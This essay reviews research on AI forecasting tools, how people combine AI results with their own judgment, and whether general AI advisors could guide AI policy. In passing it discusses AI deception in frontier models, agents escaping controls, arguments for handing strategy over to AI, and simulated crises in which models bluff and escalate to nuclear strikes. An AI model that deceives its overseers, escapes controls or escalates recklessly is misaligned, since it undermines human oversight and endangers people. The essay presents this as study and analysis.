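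For each change, the researchers asked what would happen to four measures, such as the number of corrections submitted, over days 1–14 and days 29–90. That made 40 questions, each with three possible answers: increase, decrease or little change. Four language models and 12 people familiar with the feature received the policy text and earlier data. GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right, the people averaged 50%, and the other models ranged from 39.2% to 53.3%. Always answering "increase" would have scored 40%.

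The 40 questions are much less evidence than they seem, because the correct answers about the same policy tended to agree. After the first change, seven of the eight answers were "increase". Someone who gave the most common answer for each policy all eight times would have scored 70%, so five good guesses, one per policy, were enough to beat GPT-6 Astra. The models received no data from after the changes, but all five changes happened before GPT-6 Astra's release, so it could have learned the results in training.

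The correct answers were also estimates, because Fan and colleagues used a statistical model to project what would have happened without each change. They counted a difference of more than 20% from that projection as an increase or decrease. They say their data cannot separate the effect of a policy from the effects of other changes at the same time. When they used the language models to guide simulations of daily activity, the average correlations between simulated and actual activity were between −0.10 and 0.16. An official might therefore learn the likely direction of a change but little about its timing. Weibo could at least count the results within three months, which no government could do for the effect of chip controls on catastrophic risk.

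### Precise questions and relevant ones

Making a question precise can also make it less relevant. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Question writers can either put a lot of work into defining such a term or leave it vague, in which case forecasters will answer slightly different questions. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the last two years, done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at the time. That definition works only while someone keeps good records of the largest runs.

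An official who wants to know whether chip controls are working might ask whether customs officers will seize fewer smuggled chips next year. The answer is easy to check, but seizures could fall because smuggling fell or because officers stopped looking. Suppose the controls are equally likely to be working or failing, and the seizure figures correctly indicate which 80% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of seizures would leave the official only 80% sure of whether the controls are working.

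A second indicator with the same accuracy, such as black-market chip prices, would raise that to 94% if both pointed the same way and their errors were independent. Sempere discusses combining several overlapping questions into an index in this way. An index costs more, can be dull for forecasters, and still leaves terms such as "disempowering humanity" ambiguous.

Sempere also complains that AI forecasting questions are rarely connected to decisions. One question in a Metaculus tournament was how many papers on language processing would appear on a research website by 2030. Whether a particular safety programme will succeed would be a more useful question for a funder, but might be a worse one for forecasting. He has often found it more valuable for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report containing predictions. This partially answers premise 3, because forecasters can explain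 in the report what their predictions leave out.

Some relevant questions resolve too late to reward forecasters, and some outcomes would make the reward nearly worthless. If forecasters bet on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, "no" is the safer bet, because winnings would matter little if the answer were "yes". Forecasters can instead predict what another group will forecast in a year, but an official relying on that prediction learns about the group's opinions rather than the outcome itself.

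### Questions nobody asked

A list of subquestions can be precise and relevant and still omit the one that matters. Forecasters who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule multiply the prior probability of each explanation by how well it fits the evidence. An explanation that nobody considered in effect has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Sempere suspects that such omissions are common in AI. His example is the rise of large language models, which observers in general, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in particular, failed to predict.

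Forecasters could reserve 10% for "something else", but that wouldn't tell an official what to investigate. AI systems can write thousands of questions, though the experiments on cruxes suggest that they overlook some of what their own conclusions depend on. A general advisor might overlook the same things, since it may run on the same model. Sempere warns against giving up on forecasting because of these gaps, since scenario planning could assume even more about the future and give people no way to notice that every scenario was wrong. A run of bad forecasting scores can at least alert people that something is missing.

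Answers can also depend on one another. Suppose controls would fail completely only if smugglers evaded them, allies refused to join and the rival learned to make its own chips. Each has a 10% chance, so an official who treated them as independent would put the chance of complete failure at 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival starts a crash programme, which would raise each probability from 2.5% to 40%. Each event still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all three is about 1.3%, roughly 13 times the official's estimate.

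The official could ask about the crash programme directly, if someone thought of it, or ask for the probability of every combination of answers. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. An AI tool could produce all those numbers, but only one combination will happen, so most of the forecasts would go unchecked.

### Whose losses count

Suppose the official's causal estimate is right and controls cut the risk of an incident by 7.5 percentage points. If an incident would cost $100 billion, the reduction is worth $7.5 billion. An official who counts only the $5 billion in lost sales would adopt the controls, but a colleague who adds $4 billion for harm to foreign hospitals and universities would not. Splitting the decision this way at least lets them see where they disagree.

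Values also enter earlier, when someone writes the questions. If "serious incident" means damage inside the United States, the forecast leaves out harm to people elsewhere, and an official who sees only the percentage may not notice. People can correct this by publishing the definitions and asking for forecasts under several of them, but they still have to decide which definition to use.

### Can conceptual work be split up?

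People who favour an "early handoff" defend a broader version of premise 3. In an early handoff, an AI company under pressure from a reckless competitor defers to AI systems on most strategic and research questions before building much more capable ones. Proponents say the necessary work might amount to decades of human research, and that much of it is fuzzy, philosophical and hard to verify. They argue that systems noticeably worse than people at such work could not stay on track, because the work can't easily be split into parts that weaker systems can complete.

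This is plausible, because someone has to understand a confused problem before dividing it up well. But the argument includes no experiment to support it. It is also about weak systems, while a narrow forecasting tool may run on the most capable model available, with a person or another copy of the model dividing up the work. Even if the claim is true, narrow tools could still do a large part of the job.

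Existing experiments don't directly test whether weaker systems can solve a conceptual problem once it is divided into parts. FutureSearch's subquestions slightly improved forecasts, but the main questions were already precise and the models were strong. The study in which models failed to predict their own cruxes suggests that dividing a problem is difficult, but it concerned basketball games and Metaculus questions. A better test would take a conceptual problem that experts had already solved, give its parts to weaker systems, and compare the result with a stronger system's work on the whole problem.

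The dispute over futarchy is a small example of conceptual work that people partly split up. Bloggers and economists had argued for years about whether conditional prices could guide decisions. Bailey's coin market turned one piece of the argument into something anyone could check. Inventing the two coins took special insight into futarchy, though running the market did not. Hanson accepted that the prices in such cases were biased, but he and Dynomight still disagreed about whether the flaw was minor or fundamental.

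## People as the integrators of narrow results

An official who has forecasts on lawsuits, permit delays and foreign competitors could weigh the forecasts alongside whatever they leave out, then choose a policy. According to premise 4, people can't do this well enough or fast enough. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people work with AI, but most test single judgments rather than whole policy decisions. The claim that people are too slow rests mainly on rough estimates.

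### What integration involves

Suppose the official has fifty forecasts about the approval rule, a set of scenario runs and a memo from government lawyers. Part of the official's job is to decide which results matter. A 90% chance of a lawsuit matters much more if the court is likely to suspend the rule during the case than if the rule would stay in force.

Some of the results will conflict. The forecasting tool might give the regulator a 70% chance of meeting a 90-day target, while a retired regulator says 30%. Before averaging the two, the official should check that both estimates are for the same event. If the tool starts counting when an application is complete and the retired regulator starts when the company first files, both could be right.

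If they really disagree, past accuracy is a reason to trust one more than the other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that people can give more weight to the forecasters who do best. It cites an experiment by Steinhardt on AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, so an official who simply trusted them would have relied on the forecasts that were furthest off.

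The official also has to make value judgments, because a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better result. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions a study of bakeries in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. Whether that counts as a success depends on how the bakery weighs reducing waste against losing sales.

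People can also find new options by combining results. Suppose one forecast indicates that a few inexperienced developers account for most of the accident risk, and another that permits will be slow mainly because inspectors are scarce. Neither forecast covers exemptions, but someone who reads both might propose requiring permits only from developers without a good safety record. Finally, someone has to choose an option or decide to wait for more evidence.

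In the position paper *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that AI should support policymakers' judgment, not replace it. She describes policymaking as a cycle in which governments identify a need, work out alternatives, adopt one, carry it out and evaluate it. AI tools can help at every stage, but she thinks predictions alone leave too little room for asking which future people want. This is a good description of policymaking, but it doesn't show that people do it well.

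### Pairing scenarios with forecasts

Analysts already use scenario planning to combine uncertain results. They pick a few major uncertainties, combine their possible values into different futures, and ask how a policy would do in each. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives an example with nine futures, which combine three possible timelines for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Considering the uncertainties together helps because they interact. If safety turns out to be easy, for example, people might prefer to have the benefits sooner, even though later arrival may look better when timing is considered alone.

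The number of possible futures grows quickly with each added variable. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, had variables that produced 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables with more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four futures that represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that those four futures are useful as predictions only if the experts' forecasts are.

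A policy rarely works in every future, so planners also need to know which futures are more likely. In 2020, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed linking scenarios to forecasts. Planners imagine several futures, then write short-term questions whose answers would indicate which one is becoming more likely. Forecasters estimate the probability of each answer.

Suppose the official is preparing for one future in which a rival country cooperates on AI safety and another in which it doesn't. The official thinks the chance that the rival signs an inspection agreement by the end of next year is 60% in the first future and 10% in the second. A forecasting tool puts the overall chance at 20%. If w is the probability of the first future, then 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.2, so w is 0.2. An official who had thought the two futures equally likely should either prepare more for the second or have a reason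 to think the tool is wrong.

This arrangement suits narrow tools because the question is precise and resolves soon. An automated scenario planner could suggest more possible futures. But the answer depends on the official's own figures of 60% and 10%. If the 60% should have been 30%, w would be 0.5 and the forecast would give no reason to change course.

### Whether people do better with AI than without it

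In most experiments, they do. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in 2023 to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea that December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some participants could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot instructed not to make forecasts.

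People using the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and those using the bad one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance, and one question affected it a lot. Without that question, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Some of the benefit may have come from discussing the numbers with any capable model, since even the assistant designed to forecast poorly helped.

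That was one task with a model that is now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI that did not generate text or images. The same researchers then built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses newer experiments on generative AI, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results from 420 papers. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

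| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means an average person with AI outscores about 70% of people without it. The advantage may be somewhat smaller, because small experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. The AI agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no experiments and agree on the direction of both effects.

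### Whether they do better than the AI alone

The second row of the table gives less support for using people as integrators, because on average a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2026 figure comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers didn't test the AI alone.

How well people and AI do together depends heavily on which is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the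 AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

People can still be better than AI models at forecasting AI itself. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares people with GPT-4o on 100 AI-related scientific advances, using the same evidence. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024. The advances had also already happened, and although the researchers told participants to skip any they recognised, some may have half-remembered the results.

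With newer models, people have added less. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still raising funds, so nobody could know the answers. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, and the best person's had 0.45. Combining those two rankings gave 0.67, which was worse than the model alone. However, the study combined the rankings afterwards and did not test whether people and models would do better working together.

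In the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), people in teams of three made individual forecasts on live Polymarket questions, some with AI. Ming afterwards sorted those who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
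| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The people who checked an earlier guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks they used the AI to confirm what they already believed. The nine who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models. Ming claims they also matched or beat the market, but their score was slightly worse. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. Overall, the 42 people who had AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without it. The study is only weak evidence about how officials should use a forecasting tool, because the groups were small and Ming assigned the categories after the fact.

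### When a weaker forecaster still helps

A less accurate forecaster can improve a better one if the two make different mistakes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studies this with the usual roles reversed, adding language models to existing forecasts, mostly from markets and crowds. If g is the existing forecast and f is the model's, the combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the model's weight. Let y be the outcome, A the average of (f − g)², and M the average of (f − g)(g − y). The best weight is −M/A, which improves the Brier score by M²/A.

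M is negative if the model's forecast tends to be lower than the existing one when the existing one is too high, and higher when it is too low. Suppose the two forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so A is 0.04, and suppose M is −0.008. The best weight is then 0.2, and the score improves by 0.0016. The model can improve the score even if it is less accurate than the existing forecast, as long as it tends to differ from that forecast in the right direction.

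On 4,974 questions, the best of four models had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts after calibration. A weighted combination of model and existing forecasts still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The improvement was only about half as large when the models were given the existing forecast before making their own, because their disagreements with it became less informative. Officials might also benefit from writing down an estimate before looking at the tool's, though the experiment tested models, not people.

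Tiwari and colleagues learned their weights from earlier questions and left the existing forecast unchanged until 150 of them had resolved. This may be why they found a benefit while Csaszar and colleagues, who used simple averaging and voting, did not. A ministry could learn good weights for routine forecasts, such as how long permits will take, but it will never have 150 resolved decisions about whether to require permits.

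*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that needs no weights. One person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both first judgments are right in 56% of cases. Only one is right in another 38%, and the second person picks the right answer in 70% of those, which adds 26.6 percentage points. The method is therefore right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people.

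Berger and colleagues applied the method to six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. It beat a three-person vote every time, using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it never beat the AI working alone. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a second opinion helps less when people and machines get the same cases wrong.

These experiments give officials a good reason not to adjust a tool's probability just because it feels wrong, at least where the tool has a better record than they do. The experiments are much weaker evidence about integration as a whole, because in each one the AI could do the entire task alone and someone could score its answer. A forecasting tool can't choose between permits and court orders, so it has no answer to compare with the official's.

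Dividing the work between people and AI may suit integration better than having both answer the same question. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the task may also have differed in other ways. Csaszar and colleagues similarly suggest that people could contribute most before and after a forecast, by framing the question, gathering information and acting on the answer.

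### Getting forecasts into policy

People can integrate only the results that reach them. In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* came out, Leicht argues that detailed predictions about AI rarely affect policy work, even among people close to the forecasters. He thinks many people make predictions and many advocate policies, but almost nobody works out what the predictions imply for the policies.

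Leicht's examples come from 2023 and 2024. Advocates backed California's SB 1047, a bill that relied on computing thresholds, and Leicht thinks the growing imprecision of such thresholds contributed to its veto. He also thinks advocates failed to foresee that allying closely with one political party would lead the other to repeal that party's work, as happened to President Biden's executive order on AI. Both accounts are plausible but rely on hindsight. Leicht doesn't show that anyone predicted the veto or the repeal at the time, or that better use of forecasts would have prevented them.

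Leicht's remedy is for each organisation to bet on one specific prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first would build alliances with unions and prepare policies for displaced workers. If misuse came first, that group would be nearly obsolete, but another group would have prepared for misuse. This could work for advocates, who can specialise. A government has to deal with whatever happens, so it would do better to prepare for several futures, as scenario planners do.

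Forecasters have had some influence. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential. In one public case, the funder Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, drawing partly on forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament that most existing benchmarks would become too easy within a few years. The institute's leaders concede that it is still a big challenge to fit conditional policy forecasts to what decision-makers need.

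A forecast may have more effect when it reaches someone whose job is to act on it. Pérez-Ortiz describes a system in the Australian state of Victoria that monitors symptoms reported by hospitals. Within four months, it had helped officials find and deal with six public health problems. Health officials already had the authority to respond to an outbreak, but no particular department might be responsible for acting on a forecast about AI systems in 2030.

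*AI in Strategic Foresight*, by the OECD and World Economic Forum, surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in government, business, academia and civil society. Most use AI to look for signs of change, analyse large datasets and help develop scenarios, and many report saving significant time. They also worry about reliability, transparency and bias. In the public sector, data security rules and unclear guidelines can limit what staff may use, so an official may have to combine a classified briefing with public forecasts by hand. The survey is evidence that analysts use the tools, but not that governments make better decisions because of them.

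### The argument that people are too slow

Even officials who integrate results well might finish too late. Supporters of an early handoff to AI systems describe a scenario in which a reckless competitor is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself, and a more responsible company has to build extremely powerful AI first. They guess that people would need 25 to 125 years to do the research required to build it safely. Finishing in three months would mean working 100 to 500 times faster than people could.

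Supporters think AI systems could reach that speed if they reasoned roughly as well as good human researchers. The systems might think 50 times faster than people. Replacing 1,000 researchers with 100,000 AI workers might multiply the speed by another 10 to 20, because the extra workers would partly duplicate each other's work. Working day and night would triple it. Together, these factors would make the work 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, which leaves a lot of room for delays. But if people had to check and understand the work as it was done, supporters guess that it might go only 10 times faster than people alone. By their estimates, the company therefore has to defer to the AI systems.

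Each of these figures is a guess, and the one that matters most is the three months. The required speed-up changes as follows if governments or companies slow development down:

| Time available | If the work takes 25 years | If the work takes 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 times | 500 times |
| 1 year | 25 times | 125 times |
| 2.5 years | 10 times | 50 times |
| 12.5 years | 2 times | 10 times |

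With a tenfold speed-up, people could therefore check all of the work in 2.5 to 12.5 years. That is a long delay to ask of competing companies, but the obstacle is political rather than a limit on human thought.

A slowdown could also reduce the amount of work. Much of the 25 to 125 years would be spent learning how to build extremely powerful AI safely, which the company has to do only because its competitor is about to build it. A government that delayed both companies wouldn't need to know how to do that yet. It would have to answer easier questions, such as how to detect a secret training run and what to do if a rival country refused to join.

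Supporters of a handoff can reply that governments may not act in time. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because competitors might not pause, which suggests that voluntary restraint is fragile, though OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence against this. The handoff argument therefore gives people a strong reason to negotiate a slowdown while there is still time. It supports premise 4 only if they have failed to do so.

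### Decisions that allow enough time

Most lawmaking is slow enough for people to integrate the results. The Senate bill on advanced AI dates from 2025, and after the elections of November 2026 the form of any American law was still undecided. An analyst could have spent three months integrating the forecasts on permits without delaying anything. The same is true of setting up a regulator, training inspectors, funding safety research or negotiating a treaty.

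When a decision is slow, the evidence can go out of date before anyone acts. Leicht warns that a policy can become obsolete while it is being developed. Narrow tools help because they can repeat the same fifty forecasts every week at little cost, so the official can concentrate on the ones that have changed.

Political opportunities can also be brief. Six companies signed the White House accord nine days after the incident that, according to OpenAI's report, led to its pause. Officials who had already compared permits, audits and court orders would have been in a much better position that week than officials who were just starting.

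Emergencies leave even less time. Under the bill Anthropic drafted, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A company whose agent escapes its controls may have to respond within minutes. People can handle some of these cases by deciding in advance. A company could spend six months working out which test results should stop a training run, then let an automatic check stop it. People would still have done the integration, including judging how much risk to accept.

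Rules written in advance can't cover a danger nobody imagined. Suppose a company discovers a new kind of deception in its best model, has no rule for it, and has a competitor three months behind. Working out what the deception means could take years of conceptual research, and narrow tools might offer little more than forecasts of the competitor's progress. The company could still stop using the model without understanding the deception, since stopping requires much less analysis than continuing safely. That would give people more time to think, as long as the competitor stopped too.

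## What general AI advisors would add

A company that discovers a new kind of deception in its best model might ask a general AI advisor what the deception means and what to do next. The official with the approval rule might want the same sort of help. A general advisor could:

- question the framing, for example by asking why the official has to choose this month;
- propose options that nobody has listed, such as permits only for developers without a good safety record;
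- connect fields, for example by noticing that a shortage of inspectors would make a legal deadline meaningless;
- explain trade-offs, such as how many months of delay the official would accept for a given reduction in risk.

A tool that returns only probabilities does none of this. Premise 5 depends first on whether a general advisor could do all of it well.

### The skills that deference would require

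Redwood Research describes the skills AI systems would need if people gave them much more than an advisory role. The systems would do almost all the work of building safer successors, make the strategic decisions, and handle outside dangers such as a rival's unsafe AI or terrorists with biological weapons. Redwood Research thinks this is probably the best option left if time is very short.

The systems would need good judgment where feedback is poor. For example, they would have to decide when to build a more capable successor and when to spend longer on safety, without seeing how the other choice would have turned out. They would also have to notice important considerations by themselves, including safety problems that had not appeared yet. Much of the work would be conceptually confusing, and people couldn't check the results. The systems would have to do this for the equivalent of years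 or decades of human work without becoming deluded or reinforcing one another's mistakes.

Redwood Research doesn't think general AI advisors would have to be superhuman. It suggests aiming for the judgment of top human experts in AI safety, because the systems could then improve their own judgment and that of their successors. If each generation passes on 80% of its flaws to the next, about 11% of the original flaws remain after ten generations. If each passes on 120%, the flaws grow about sixfold over the same period. These hypothetical figures illustrate why a small difference in the first systems could matter so much. Redwood Research is fairly confident that systems above some level would keep improving in this way, but admits that nobody really knows what level is enough.

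One objection is that the top experts disagree strongly about what to do, so matching them may not be good enough. Redwood Research replies that experiments could settle many of these disputes, and that AI systems could pursue several experts' approaches at once. Mistakes within the range of reasonable expert opinion might make the work five times slower without ruining it. This reply is more convincing for research than for the approval rule, since a country can't both have the rule and not have it to see which works better.

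Redwood Research calls rushed deference hugely risky and would much rather buy time. It guesses that if the first systems are good enough and have about a month's lead over outside dangers, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though it puts a question mark after the figure. But meeting those conditions is a large part of the difficulty. If the chance of meeting them were 50%, and failure always followed when they weren't met, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

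Testing the systems beforehand would also be difficult. The tests would have to show how the systems behave on tasks that nobody can check, and some of the actions in question, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to try out. Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months, and much easier with a few years. Until the systems were good enough at strategy, people could keep making those decisions themselves. These requirements describe what a competent advisor would have to be able to do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has built one.

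### Measuring strategic skill

Supporters of a more modest kind of system, sometimes called an "AI intellectual", think people exaggerate the difficulty. Such software could judge which companies should replace their chief executives, or which systems of government do most for economic growth. The writers and forecasters people trust on such questions mostly work from public information, which a language model can read too. They stand out for their careful analysis, and supporters see no reason why AI systems couldn't learn it.

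Sceptics reply that AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. Supporters answer that coding is only partly checkable. A test can show that a program works, but not that its code is simple, well documented and easy to maintain, and models have become better at those things as well. Supporters also think people can measure strategic skill without a perfect test. They could:

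- ask a system to predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question through;
- have it play games that require long-term strategy, such as Civilization V;
- score its forecasts on both concrete and speculative subjects;
- check its arguments for contradictions and factual errors, and compare the answers of larger and smaller models.

These tests would be better at exposing bad advisors than at identifying good ones. A system that predicted experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and predicting their disagreements wouldn't resolve them. A game has fixed rules and a winner, unlike an open-ended governance question. A system could also forecast lawsuits accurately without thinking of a better law. The tests are informative about advice only if skill at the tested tasks carries over to the rest of the job. Supporters point out that employers face the same problem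 with human advisors, but employers have long experience of which human abilities tend to go together.

Supporters expect only modest gains from better analysis. Conventional wisdom is often decent, and leaders often make bad decisions out of stubbornness or conflicts of interest, even though someone has already recommended the right course. By one rough guess, improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. If the same is true of governments, an excellent advisor would not improve some of their worst decisions.

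### Questioning the framing

In Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), the author wrote four requests for advice, drafted the answers a good advisor would give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

One request comes from the head of an AI company. The safety team has seen worrying behaviour in the latest model and recommends a pause. The team can't prove the model is systematically deceptive, but it can't rule it out. Two competitors are rumoured to be close to the same capabilities and apparently aren't pausing. The head believes the company's safety culture is better than theirs.

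Forethought's ideal advisor suggests alternatives to simply pausing or continuing: a 90-day pause with conditions for resuming, publishing the findings, or asking the competitors directly whether they would stop too. It warns that the rumours may be wrong and that anyone running a laboratory would like to believe its safety culture is superior. It also asks under what conditions the laboratory's head would ever pause, and whether the board and outside auditors should take part in the decision.

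Forethought rated the real answers "fairly bad". The systems mostly gave overly detailed analyses of the strategic situation and recommended a course of action. They rarely questioned the decision process or pointed out biases. When an executive was about to divide computing power between teams at a meeting, the systems similarly gave detailed opinions on the teams' plans. Forethought wanted them to ask whether such an important decision should be made in that meeting.

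The systems did somewhat better with a Senate aide who asked which health bills to prioritise. A couple mentioned, but only in passing, how much good a pandemic preparedness bill could do, even though it would win few votes. Forethought found the answers to a fourth request, for career advice, acceptable.

This is weak evidence. The author spent a couple of days on the exercise, called the conclusions very tentative, and judged the answers against a personal standard. Without answers from human advisors for comparison, it is also hard to know how unusual these faults are, since consultants may also prefer to answer the question the client is paying for.

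The systems may also be able to question a decision process but only do so when asked. In that case, an official could get much of the benefit by adding "What is wrong with the way I am deciding this?" to the request. Forethought drafted instructions that AI companies could give their models to encourage this behaviour, though the exercise did not test whether they work. Under the draft, models should avoid overdoing it and challenge the framing only if the user is likely to be grateful, at least in hindsight, which probably rules out an evaluator with 72 hours to report a dangerous model.

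### Finding options and pursuing them

AI research provides stronger evidence on what AI systems do with their own ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, systems that work through long tasks by themselves, the main questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work.

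One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data it isn't suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running models, further credit for computing hardware, and full web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those in the original papers, but the agents tested them badly. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, tried one, saw some positive results and committed to it after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that the internal workings offered no useful signal, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

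Criticism didn't lead the agents to fix the underlying problems in their work. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the data or the method, as they needed to. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the other AI reviewing tools. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running models unspent.

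Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped lead the study, object to using extinction probabilities in policy. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and the available records so that others could check their conclusions, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better, and the researchers planned to test some.

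An official who asks for alternatives to the approval rule could run into the same problem. The advisor might produce a sensible list of measures, then discard the best one because of a weak argument. The official could guard against this by deciding personally which measures on the list deserve further study. Narrow tools could then forecast how each would work out.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The agents even gave up claims that would have made their papers more attractive, so the papers failed because of poor judgment rather than dishonesty.

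### Connecting one finding with another

Mentioning law, economics and engineering in the same answer is easier for an advisor than using what it learns in one part of the analysis to revise its conclusions in another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on the harder task from 21 simulated nuclear crises, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose both a public signal and a private action. These could differ, so models could bluff.

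The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, and much of it was perceptive. They tracked whether opponents did what they had announced, and in games without a deadline their predictions were generally accurate. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in those games that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it, and it lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight.

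GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to account for how a deadline might change its behaviour. On what proved to be the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign instead. Gemini had information about the deadline but relied too much on GPT-5.2's past behaviour.

In another game, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, yet predicted only a further threat. Payne regards this as seeing the danger without acting on it. But the example is not clear-cut, because GPT-5.2 chose only a final nuclear warning, which one of the game's built-in random accidents turned into all-out war. In a clearer example, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn.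 An official who reads a similar caveat in a memo might assume it had affected the recommendation.

The models also never made a concession in more than 600 choices, even when they were losing. Eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender. An advisor with that habit would be a poor guide to AI negotiations with a rival country, where a small concession might win an inspection agreement.

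Players in a game have a reason to fight that advisors don't, and Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change in behaviour. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in Payne's games were also aggressive.

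### Weighing arguments

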